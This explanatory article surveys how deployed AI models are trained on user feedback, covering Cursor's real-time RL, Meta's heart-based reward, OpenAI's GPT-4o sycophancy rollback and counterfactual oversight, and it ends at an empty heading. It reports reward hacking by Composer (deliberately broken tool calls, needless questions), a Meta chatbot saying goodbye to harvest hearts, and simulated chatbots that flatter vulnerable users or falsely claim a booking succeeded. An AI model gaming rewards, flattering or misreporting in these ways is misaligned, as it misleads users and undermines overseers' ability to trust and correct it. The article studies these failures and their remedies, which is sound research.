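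Self-distillation can make this problem permanent. Suppose a model gives a right answer a probability of 80%, and a mistaken objection lowers that to 40%. The advantage is −0.7, so training makes the right answer less likely for later users who never objected. If the objection barely changes the probability, it has almost no effect on training. The method therefore works best on models that already resist bad corrections. The instruction to use the user's message as a guide may make the model more likely to accept a mistaken objection.

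Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself tell a harmless correction from an attempt to manipulate the model. They suggest adding principles for interpreting feedback to the prompt that contains the user's reply. In RLHI, the rewriting prompt instructs the model to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise, and the quality filter removes some bad rewrites. Neither paper reports how many false corrections get past these defences. The self-distillation experiments are somewhat reassuring, since Qwen3-8B scored 36.6% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, before training and 36.5% after. But that was one round of training on a fixed set of logs. In a live system, a model that had become quicker to give way would also learn more from the next mistaken objection. Training on users' approval has already made some deployed chatbots more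 sycophantic.

### Privacy and consent

Follow-up messages can contain medical details, company figures or anything else a user needed help with. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access, but someone who corrects an answer at work may not expect the correction to become training data. Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on conversations may leak private information, and Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and governance. An RLHI persona is also a profile of its user, even if it lists only style preferences. A user can ask the operator to delete a persona or a note in memory. Removing one conversation's influence from a model's weights is much harder, so the operator needs consent before training.

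## Retraining every few hours on user behaviour: Cursor

Cursor, the code-editor company, updates the weights of its model Composer while people are using it. Composer is an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours. The training signal comes from what users do with Composer's work, such as keeping an edit or complaining about it. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback during deployment, although any one user has almost no influence on the result.

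### From user behaviour to a new checkpoint

Each cycle has five steps.

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.
2. The editor records how users respond, over billions of tokens of interaction.
3. Software turns the responses into rewards and calculates how to adjust all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites. One of them is CursorBench, which consists of tasks from its own engineers' sessions.
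5. If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint and starts again.

Cursor hasn't published the full reward. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures of quality that Cursor uses in live experiments, and the reward probably uses something similar. One is the "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after a fixed time. For the other, a language model reads the user's next message to judge whether they were satisfied. A user who moves on to another feature probably was, and one who pastes in an error report probably wasn't.

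Most of Composer's training still happens before release. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model makes several attempts at each coding problem in a simulated session, and training favours the better ones. Jackson and colleagues explain that it is much easier to simulate a user's computer than the user. Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models also sometimes detect a simulation and try tricks in it that they don't use with real users.

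The human feedback costs Cursor almost nothing per query, because users keep or delete the model's code anyway. But users get poorer code when a new checkpoint turns out worse than the old one.

### How a reward becomes an update

Cursor first used this kind of training on Tab, a smaller model that predicts a programmer's next edit. If Tab is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, and the user can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can then give these rewards:

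- 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the user rejects it
- 0 if Tab shows nothing

If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when *p* is above 25%. For a threshold of 40%, the rewards would be 0.6 and −0.4. Cursor's real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on whether Tab then suggests edits elsewhere in the code.

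A policy-gradient method uses these rewards to change the model. The model's choices are partly random, so it sometimes shows a suggestion and sometimes doesn't in similar situations. Training makes choices that earned a positive reward more probable and choices that earned a negative one less probable. In symbols, the direction in which to move the weights *θ* is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \times R(s,a)\right]$$

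Here *J* is the average reward, *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is the model's action, and *π* is the probability the model gave that action. The term before the multiplication sign is the change in the weights that would most increase this probability. Multiplying by the reward *R* makes the change larger for larger rewards and reverses it for negative ones. 𝔼 means an average over many cases.

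Suppose the same kind of situation comes up 1,000 times and Tab shows a suggestion in 500 of them. If users accept 10% of these suggestions, the 50 acceptances earn 37.5 points and the 450 rejections lose 112.5. The total is −75, so Tab learns to show fewer suggestions. If users accept 40%, the total is +75 and Tab learns to show more. In the first case, a single acceptance would wrongly push the model to show more, but averaging over all 500 suggestions corrects this.

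The formula works only with on-policy data, meaning choices made by the model being trained. After an update, the old records describe the previous model's suggestions. They may contain thousands of rejections of suggestions the new model no longer makes, and nothing about its new ones. Cursor therefore has to release the new model to find out how users respond to it. In 2025, rolling out a Tab checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson and colleagues add that training Composer on older data would raise the risk of over-optimization.

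In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, used a small separate model to limit unwanted suggestions. The model scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain instead chose to train Tab itself, so that it could use what it had already learned about code.

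### What the training achieved

The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that increase is relative, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain was that fewer unwanted suggestions interrupted users. With an old acceptance rate of 25%, for example, rejected suggestions would have fallen by about 28%.

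For Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or the new version:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but the first two are small. Cursor doesn't give the underlying rates or the number of users, so outsiders can't calculate how certain the results are. Simulated training seems to have improved Composer much more. Its CursorBench score rose from 44.2 in version 1.5 to 61.3 in version 2, though a test score and users' behaviour aren't directly comparable.

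Tencent Cloud reports a larger gain from live data with a different method. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a code-completion model on the code that its users eventually left in place. When the model makes a suggestion, the software records the text before and after the cursor. Once the user has finished working between those two points, the software takes the code there as the right answer. Another language model cuts this down to the part the user needed at the time. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Echo learns by imitating the user's final code instead of from rewards, so each example shows the correction as well as that the user wanted one.

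Outsiders have found it harder to test Cursor's method because they lack the users. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), from the team behind the training software RLinf, rebuilds the Tab loop. Its editor plugin can report whether a user accepts each suggestion within ten seconds, but in the experiment a language model scored the suggestions in place of users. A small model's score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, higher than that of a model from the same family about 20 times its size. A language model gave the scores in both training and testing, so the experiment shows that the software works but not that programmers would prefer the trained model's suggestions.

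### Why one user cannot steer the model

A small improvement is hard to detect because individual responses vary so much. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of interactions needed for each version in an A/B test:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here *p* is the average of the two versions' success rates and *d* is the difference between them. With this many interactions, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

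If users keep half of the old model's edits, a relative improvement of 2.28% raises the rate from 50% to 51.14%, so *d* is 0.0114 and *n* is about 31,000. The 50% is illustrative but realistic. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites Baumann and colleagues' analysis of 6,000 sessions, in which 44% of agent-written code survived into the final saved version.

The table shows how long one person would take to supply enough data for both versions, at 50 interactions a day:

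| Change in success rate | Interactions per version | Time for one user |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51.14% (Composer's gain, illustrative base) | 31,000 | 3.4 years |
| 44% to 45% (the same relative gain) | 39,000 | 4.3 years |
| 25.7% to 35.7% (Echo's gain) | 340 | 2 weeks |
| 50% to 90% (a strong personal preference) | 20 | 1 day |

Cursor can pool its users' responses. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day in 2025, so 62,000 requests came in about every 13 seconds, though many of them didn't lead to a suggestion.

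The last row shows why one person's feedback can still be enough to personalise a model. If a user nearly always deletes comments from the code, a personal model can learn this in a day. But a shared model has to improve for users on average, and one person's habits are mostly noise for that purpose.

Differences between users add to the noise. In a study of agent use that Cursor describes, developers with one standard deviation more years of experience accepted the agent's edits at about a 6% higher rate. That is more than twice Composer's gain, so a checkpoint could look better because more experienced people happened to use it. Random assignment prevents such differences from being systematic, but repeated responses from the same person still contain less information than responses from different people, so the number of interactions needed is probably higher than in the table.

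Pooling users' behaviour may also make Composer suit occasional users less well. The most active 10% of users account for nearly two-thirds of the tokens used on Cursor, so Composer may learn mainly from them unless Cursor adjusts for this.

### Two reward hacks

Live training gave Composer new ways to raise its reward without helping users. Jackson and colleagues describe two.

The first involved tool calls, the commands with which Composer reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The policy gradient can produce this behaviour even though discarded examples have no direct effect on training. Each ordinary failure shifts probability from what the model did to the alternatives, which included broken calls that training never penalised.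 Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

The second hack was to ask needless questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Some questions are useful, but a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

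Tab's simplified reward has the same structure, since an edit with a 20% chance of acceptance earns −0.05 on average and showing nothing earns zero. Tab is meant to show nothing in that case, because the programmer can just keep typing. But a Composer user has asked for work to be done, so Composer's reward has to penalise doing nothing.

### Do real users make hacking easier to notice?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking but makes it harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get work done, so each attempted hack in effect gives the developers a bug report.

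Naman Jain (2026) gives some support for this in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, writing that live experiments catch changes that look fine to an automated grader but feel worse to developers. Users would also notice an agent that keeps asking questions. However, Cursor attributes the discovery of that hack to monitoring rather than complaints, and it doesn't explain how it found the broken tool calls. Monitoring works in simulations too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a simulated task in which this later version of the model had to restore a deleted function and recovered part of it from a leftover cache file. Cursor found this with monitoring tools, without any users.

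The argument also depends on a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves: a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. Users can only react to what they see, and they usually respond within an hour of an edit. Several kinds of harm would probably escape them:

- Code with a security hole can run perfectly until someone attacks it months later.
- An agent can make a failing test pass by weakening the test.
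- A quick fix can duplicate code that exists elsewhere, which leaves extra work for whoever maintains the program.
- A program can leak the data of its customers, who never see the code and have no part in the feedback.

In all these cases the user may keep the edit, and training then makes similar edits more likely. Users may accept even visible dangers. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Echo has the same weakness because it treats whatever code the user leaves behind as correct. To penalise hidden harms, a company needs checks that don't depend on the user's reaction, such as security scans or expert review of a sample of kept edits.

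Frequent releases also make gradual decline harder to catch. If each checkpoint were 0.1% worse than the last on some measure, no comparison of consecutive checkpoints would reveal it. At one checkpoint every five hours, the loss would add up to 13% in 30 days. Also comparing each new checkpoint with a fixed older one would expose the decline.

### What prevents an update after every query

Software can already update a model after very little feedback. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a personal agent that learns from its user's corrections and repeated requests. Training runs on a separate server so that it doesn't delay replies. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, train an agent during deployment on a single stream of tasks. Their system stores past attempts and trains on them more than once, so it needs fewer tasks. However, the stored attempts come from earlier versions of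 the model, and Cursor tries to avoid training on such data.

Noise is the main obstacle when many people share a model. An update based on one response would mostly reflect chance and that user's habits. Even a clear correction may suit only the person who made it. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) also points out that a single reply can imply several changes that apply under different conditions.

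Serving the versions is also difficult. At Tab's volume, an update after each request would create about 4,600 versions a second, and most answers would come from versions that were already out of date. Copying the weights is less of a problem. Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, but each training step changes them so little that Cursor can send the differences in a few gigabytes. Giving every user a separate model would be harder, because each full copy would take up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, and a server could no longer process different users' requests together with the same weights. Small add-on sets of weights reduce these problems, so they are a more practical way to personalize the model than full copies.

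Testing before release takes the longest. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for Copilot's edit suggestions and puts each new model through offline tests, use by its own engineers and A/B tests. An A/B test sensitive enough to detect Composer's gain would need about 62,000 interactions, so an update made after a single query would need about 62,000 more interactions to test. If a company skipped the test, one bad update could affect all its users before anyone had checked it.

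Storing lessons in a memory instead of retraining the model avoids some of these problems. *Learning on the Job* (2026) notes that each weight update requires training infrastructure and a new round of safety tests, and can make a model forget things it knew. Its agent instead looks up short lessons from past tasks. With only a right-or-wrong verdict after each task, the agent succeeded 1.6 times as often as a baseline that could look up documents but didn't learn. With corrections after the fact, it succeeded 2.6 times as often as the baseline.

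Weight updates still have advantages. On the one adversarial task that Fallah and colleagues used, the updates carried over to new situations better than examples in the prompt and led to less forgetting. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can improve how an agent uses its stored experience, and recommends studying the two together. A practical arrangement is to save a user's correction in memory immediately and update shared weights every few hours using many users' responses, after tests.

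### When agents work for hours

Composer's five-hour cycle depends on users reacting quickly, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks in the background and return to the user only every few hours. Usage elsewhere is already moving that way. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, examines 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026. Users rarely stepped in, and the agent worked alone in between. The sessions averaged about 59 model calls.

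If a user responds after eight hours and Cursor releases a checkpoint every five, the response is about a model that is already one or two versions old. Cursor would have to release checkpoints less often or train on older data. It would also get fewer responses, but Jackson and colleagues expect them to be clearer, because the user judges a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. By the rule of thumb, if a better model makes three times as much difference to these judgments, a ninth as many are enough, so clearer feedback could make up for a large drop in quantity.

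A user's rejection is little help in finding the mistake. If an agent makes hundreds of tool calls and the user rejects the result, a policy gradient lowers the probability of all those calls, including the good ones. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor added a way to correct a single step. It inserts a short hint where the model went wrong, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model by self-distillation. The hint takes the place of a user's reply. Cursor uses these hints in its own training runs. To do the same with live users, someone or something would first have to work out which of several hundred steps the complaint was about.

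## Training on user approval: Meta's reactions and OpenAI's GPT-4o

Cursor rewards Composer for what users do with its code. Chats seldom show so clearly what users do with an answer, so Meta and OpenAI have trained their chatbots on the buttons users press to show approval. These ratings cost nothing to collect, but they record how users felt when they read an answer, and users can like an answer that doesn't help them. Training on these ratings can make a model more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

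### How a heart becomes a reward

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a response to give it a heart, which Meta calls a "Love" reaction. About one response in 1,000 gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain how they turned these hearts into a training signal.

Meta chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts better predicted which new users would return. When a new user's share of hearted responses on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who enjoy chatting may both give more hearts and return more often.

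The training had four steps.

1. The team took a million responses from live conversations, 100,000 of which had received a heart. At the normal rate, it takes about 100 million responses to collect that many hearts.
2. They labelled each response 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't, and trained a small language model to predict the label from the response and the conversation before it.
3. The chatbot, a version of Llama 3 70B, wrote four responses to each new prompt. The small model scored them, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely.
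4. The team also trained the chatbot on two other rewards, one for helpfulness and one for safety, which came from the judgments of paid annotators. Each reward had its own prompts and a weight that set how much it counted.

In the second step, the small model learns by minimising

$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

Here *y* is the label and *p* is the predicted probability of a heart. If a response has a heart, a prediction of 5% gives a loss of 3.0 and a prediction of 50% gives 0.7. Most of the 0 labels come from users who pressed nothing, so a missing heart counts against a response even if the user liked it but never uses the button.

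The resulting model scored a hearted response above one without a heart 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But it was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Many of the responses it scored highest were warm farewells.

### More hearts, less help

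Han and colleagues compared three versions of the chatbot in a live A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each version. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and changed only the weight for hearts:

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million responses | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
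| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The highest weight increased hearts by 28% (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%), and the lower weight increased them by 9.7% (about 1% to 19%). Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if repeated hearts from one user were independent. The 28% increase amounts to only 280 extra hearts per million responses, and the rest of the users gave no sign of whether they liked the change.

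Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary. If the scores in the table are on that scale, the drop of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original chatbot's response about 56% of the time.

The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot also learned a reward hack. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to have a heart. The version with the highest weight began to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. The team did not see this repetition at the lower weight, but both trained versions asked only about half as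 many follow-up questions as the original.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

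OpenAI published two accounts that week. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it attributed the sycophancy to an update that focused too much on short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward in reinforcement learning.

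The second account is more careful about causes than the first:

| Claim | How firmly OpenAI makes it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | As a fact |
| Offline tests and A/B tests looked good, and no release test measured sycophancy | As a fact |
| Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | As a fact |
| Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check | As a belief |
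| User ratings amplified the shift | As likely |
| Memory made the sycophancy worse | In some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI could find out how much the ratings mattered by training the same update without them and comparing the two models. Neither account includes such a comparison.

The record of the release decision is clearer. The expert testers had not flagged sycophancy as such, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite their unease because the users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call". OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, so they were a weak check on a model trained to earn good ratings, since a model that flatters people should do well in both training and testing.

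OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block it, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. In the first account, OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily, but it didn't explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

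### When approval and benefit come apart

A shopper who is falsely told that a television has every feature she wants will be pleased with the advice until the television arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *RLHS*, using a chatbot that advised simulated shoppers on three products whose features only the chatbot could see. Shoppers scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature they required. If the product had that feature, the score was the lowest price of any product with the feature divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

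The team trained small Llama models on ratings that the simulated shoppers gave right after the conversation. Satisfaction rose steadily while the shoppers' true score fell, eventually below zero, which meant that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the shopper had asked for.

Real users who discover such a mistake may never go back to rate the answer. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 10% of them press thumbs-up, while only 2% of the 400 dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. The company sees 60 positive ratings and 8 negative ones, an approval rate of 88%, although only 60% of users are satisfied.

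*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 by their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort beliefs, most often because the AI validated what the user already thought. Users gave more thumbs-up to conversations with the potential to distort. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. At Meta, training on hearts also had some of its largest effects on relationship support. The researchers could rarely tell from a conversation whether anyone had come to harm.

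### Learning whom to flatter

Averaging feedback over many users protects a shared model from one person's habits, but less so when the model can recognise a group that rewards bad answers. Suppose 98% of users reward honesty with +1 and flattery with −1, and the other 2% do the reverse. A model that is honest with everyone gets an average reward of 0.96, and one that flatters everyone gets −0.96. A model that flatters only the 2% gets 1.0, so training favours telling the two groups apart.

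Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that this can happen in a simulation. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In a therapy setting, some simulated users approved when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit. When all users did this, the chatbot learned to encourage such habits within a few rounds. When only 2% did, it learned to identify them from their descriptions and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. Those descriptions hinted that the users were gullible, but the result held without the hint.

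In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after this training. When 2% of users in the therapy setting were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. A release test that reports average sycophancy, such as the one OpenAI has promised, could therefore miss flattery aimed at a few people.

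Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to give exploitable ratings, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such users are. A few people can also distort a shared model through their ratings.

### Does approval training cause most sycophancy?

More recent work gives a formal account of when training on approval makes a model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the ideal result of RLHF:

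$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here π₀ is the original model's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x*, *r* is the reward, and *β* sets how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and every answer that agrees with it earns a reward *g* higher than every answer that corrects it. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*<sup>βg</sup>. If the model originally agreed 20% of the time and *g* is 0.5, agreement rises to 40% when *β* is 2 and to 65% when *β* is 4. If corrections instead earn 0.5 more than agreement, agreement falls to 8% when *β* is 2.

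Shapira and colleagues then measured which answers public reward models score higher. For each question where the user was mistaken, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement had the higher average reward on about 30 to 40% of the questions. When they had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts.

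Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that most sycophancy arises earlier. They tested three small open models after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training then changed the scores by these amounts, in percentage points:

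| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a right answer after an objection | −5.4 | +3.3 | −5.8 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 0.0 | +2.2 | +7.2 |
| Flattery in personal advice | −2.4 | +4.0 | −0.8 |

The largest increase in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards verifiably correct answers.

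The two results are compatible, because training on a reward that favours agreement on a third of questions and correction on the rest can raise or lower average sycophancy, depending on the test. Yang and colleagues also studied published training data rather than live ratings. Much of the supervised fine-tuning data came from larger models that had already undergone preference training, so some of the sycophancy may have come from that earlier training.

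Their findings weaken the assumption that thumbs ratings must have caused the GPT-4o problem. OpenAI also uses supervised fine-tuning when it updates a model, and its April update changed several things at once. The ratings remain a plausible cause because they were a new reward and OpenAI has seen users favour agreeable answers.

### Delayed ratings, separate raters and smaller weights

Asking for the rating later is the remedy with the most direct experimental support. Liang and colleagues let the simulated shoppers see the likely result of a purchase before they rated the chatbot. A language model generated this result from the product's real features, not the chatbot's claims, so raising the shopper's expectations no longer earned a better rating. The shoppers' true score now rose during training and ended above zero. In a study with human participants, this training also improved the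 outcome and satisfaction.

This method suits shopping because anyone can check whether a television has 8K resolution, but nobody can simulate the result of marriage advice as reliably. A company could wait for the real result, but Han and colleagues found that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from a chatbot's responses. Retention is also an imperfect measure of benefit, because people may return out of dependence. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) warns against relying on immediate satisfaction for this reason.

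Using raters other than the user could reduce sycophancy, because they may not share the false belief that makes a user approve of a wrong answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but haven't tested, that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The model also usually has no information about a separate rater, so it can't tailor its flattery to that person. However, a million one-minute judgments at $20 an hour would cost about $330,000, while Meta got its million labels free.

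Meta's experiment is the best evidence on limiting the weight of approval. Reducing the weight from 0.3 to 0.1 removed the repeated goodbyes and most of the loss in helpfulness, but also about two-thirds of the gain in hearts. The chatbot still asked fewer questions. Han and colleagues suggest counting the predicted heart only when a response also scores well on helpfulness, which should keep the chatbot from becoming less helpful to get more hearts.

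Developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example with a reward gap of 0.5, a penalty of 0.5 would keep agreement at its original 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. In practice, the developer needs software that detects false beliefs and subtle endorsements of them, and the model may learn to exploit that software's mistakes.

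Williams and colleagues ran into this problem when they used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking users out of travelling, which the filter often missed. Adding standard safety data also did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The added data did improve the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

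### What users notice and annotators miss

Replacing users with annotators would not remove the bias towards agreement. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested did not depend on live thumbs ratings, yet they favoured agreement on about a third of the questions. Annotators may also prefer a supportive answer even when they don't share the user's belief. Han and colleagues note that annotators apply guidelines written by researchers, while users know what they wanted from the conversation. If the prompt doesn't state what the user wanted, an annotator can't easily tell that the answer missed it.

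User feedback also helped expose the GPT-4o problem. It was among the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend after the release, when far more people were using the model than in the A/B test. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong.

Ratings can therefore be more reliable for finding failures than for deciding what to reward. A company could send conversations with a thumbs-down to separate reviewers and train only on the reviewers' judgments. If one conversation in 1,000 gets a thumbs-down and each review takes a minute, this adds about 0.03 cents to the average cost of a conversation. Reviewers would also need a random sample of unrated conversations, because flattered users have no reason to give a thumbs-down.

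## Consulting a human at random: counterfactual oversight

Reviewing a random sample of outputs can reveal mistakes that users don't report. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on the AI alignment website Arbital, researcher Paul Christiano proposed using random samples to supervise systems that make far more decisions than people could check. The system sends a person a tiny share of its decisions, chosen at random, but it always acts on its prediction of what the person would say. The oversight is "counterfactual" because it usually depends on what a person would have said if asked.

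### A coin toss for every decision

One of Christiano's examples is a system that trades assets. Suppose it buys anything whose price it expects to rise tomorrow. This rule will sometimes lead to bad purchases, such as unethical or legally risky ones, and nobody can list every exception in advance. A person who reviewed such a purchase might object, and the system should take that possible objection into account even when nobody reviews the purchase.

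Each decision that needs human feedback goes through these steps:

1. The system tosses a biased coin, which comes up heads with a small probability. Christiano's example is 0.001%, or one in 100,000.
2. If the coin comes up heads, the system sends a person the relevant details. The person's judgment can arrive long after the decision.
3. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what the person would say if asked, and acts on that prediction.

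The predictor learns from the real judgments how people respond, so consulting a person mainly improves later decisions and may come too late to stop the action they were asked about. The Atari Blocker was an early model that learned to stand in for a human, but its overseers stopped labelling when it took over. In Christiano's scheme, people keep giving judgments for as long as the system runs.

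The system must not be able to predict the coin flip that determines whether a person checks its decision. If people checked only trades made at midnight, training could teach the system to trade carefully at midnight without improving its behaviour during the day. When the coin is unpredictable, the checked decisions are a random sample of all decisions, so good average performance on a large sample is evidence of good average performance overall. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano has the system decide before anyone chooses whether to check the decision. He doubts that researchers would ever need cryptographically secure random numbers for this.

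Unlike Waymo's method of asking when uncertain, random checks also cover decisions that the system was confidently wrong about.

### Cheap on average, blind to rare errors

Suppose a system makes a billion decisions a day and each consultation takes 15 minutes, which costs $5 at the $20 an hour used in earlier examples. At Christiano's rate, people would judge 10,000 decisions a day. This would cost $50,000, or 0.005 cents per decision averaged over all the decisions the system makes. A one-minute review of every decision would cost about $333 million a day.

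However, a sample this small rarely contains a rare error:

| How often the error occurs | Errors per day | Average wait until one is sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 decisions | 1,000,000 | 2.4 hours |
| Once in a million decisions | 1,000 | 100 days |
| Once in a billion decisions | 1 | 274 years |

In every row, the system makes about 100,000 such errors, on average, for each one a person sees, and the person might not recognise it as an error.

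Finding no errors in a sample is only weak reassurance. If people check 10,000 decisions in a day and find no errors, and would have recognised any present, the true error rate could still be as high as three in 10,000 at 95% confidence, or 300,000 errors a day. After 100 days without an error, the upper limit would be 3,000 a day. To sample the one-in-a-million error about once a day, the operator would have to raise the consultation rate to 0.1%, which would cost $5 million a day.

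Safety against rare errors therefore depends on the predictor anticipating objections to things no person has yet judged. Christiano thinks a capable system could often do this from other information. For example, if someone says "Please be careful with those boxes", a listener can infer that the speaker would object to dropping them. A weak system might need to consult people regularly, although many similar systems could share the resulting data.

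Christiano gives two reasons not to lower the consultation rate to zero. The predictor needs some real judgments, and people who are never consulted may forget how to do the job. Keeping people in practice is easy, because one person can oversee thousands of machines and carefully review a few decisions a day. *Humans get different counterfactuals* raises a related worry about methods that depend on very unlikely events. If such an event occurred, people might conclude that their models of the world must be wrong and behave strangely. This matters less for a system with 10,000 consultations a day, because being consulted is routine.

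### More time to think

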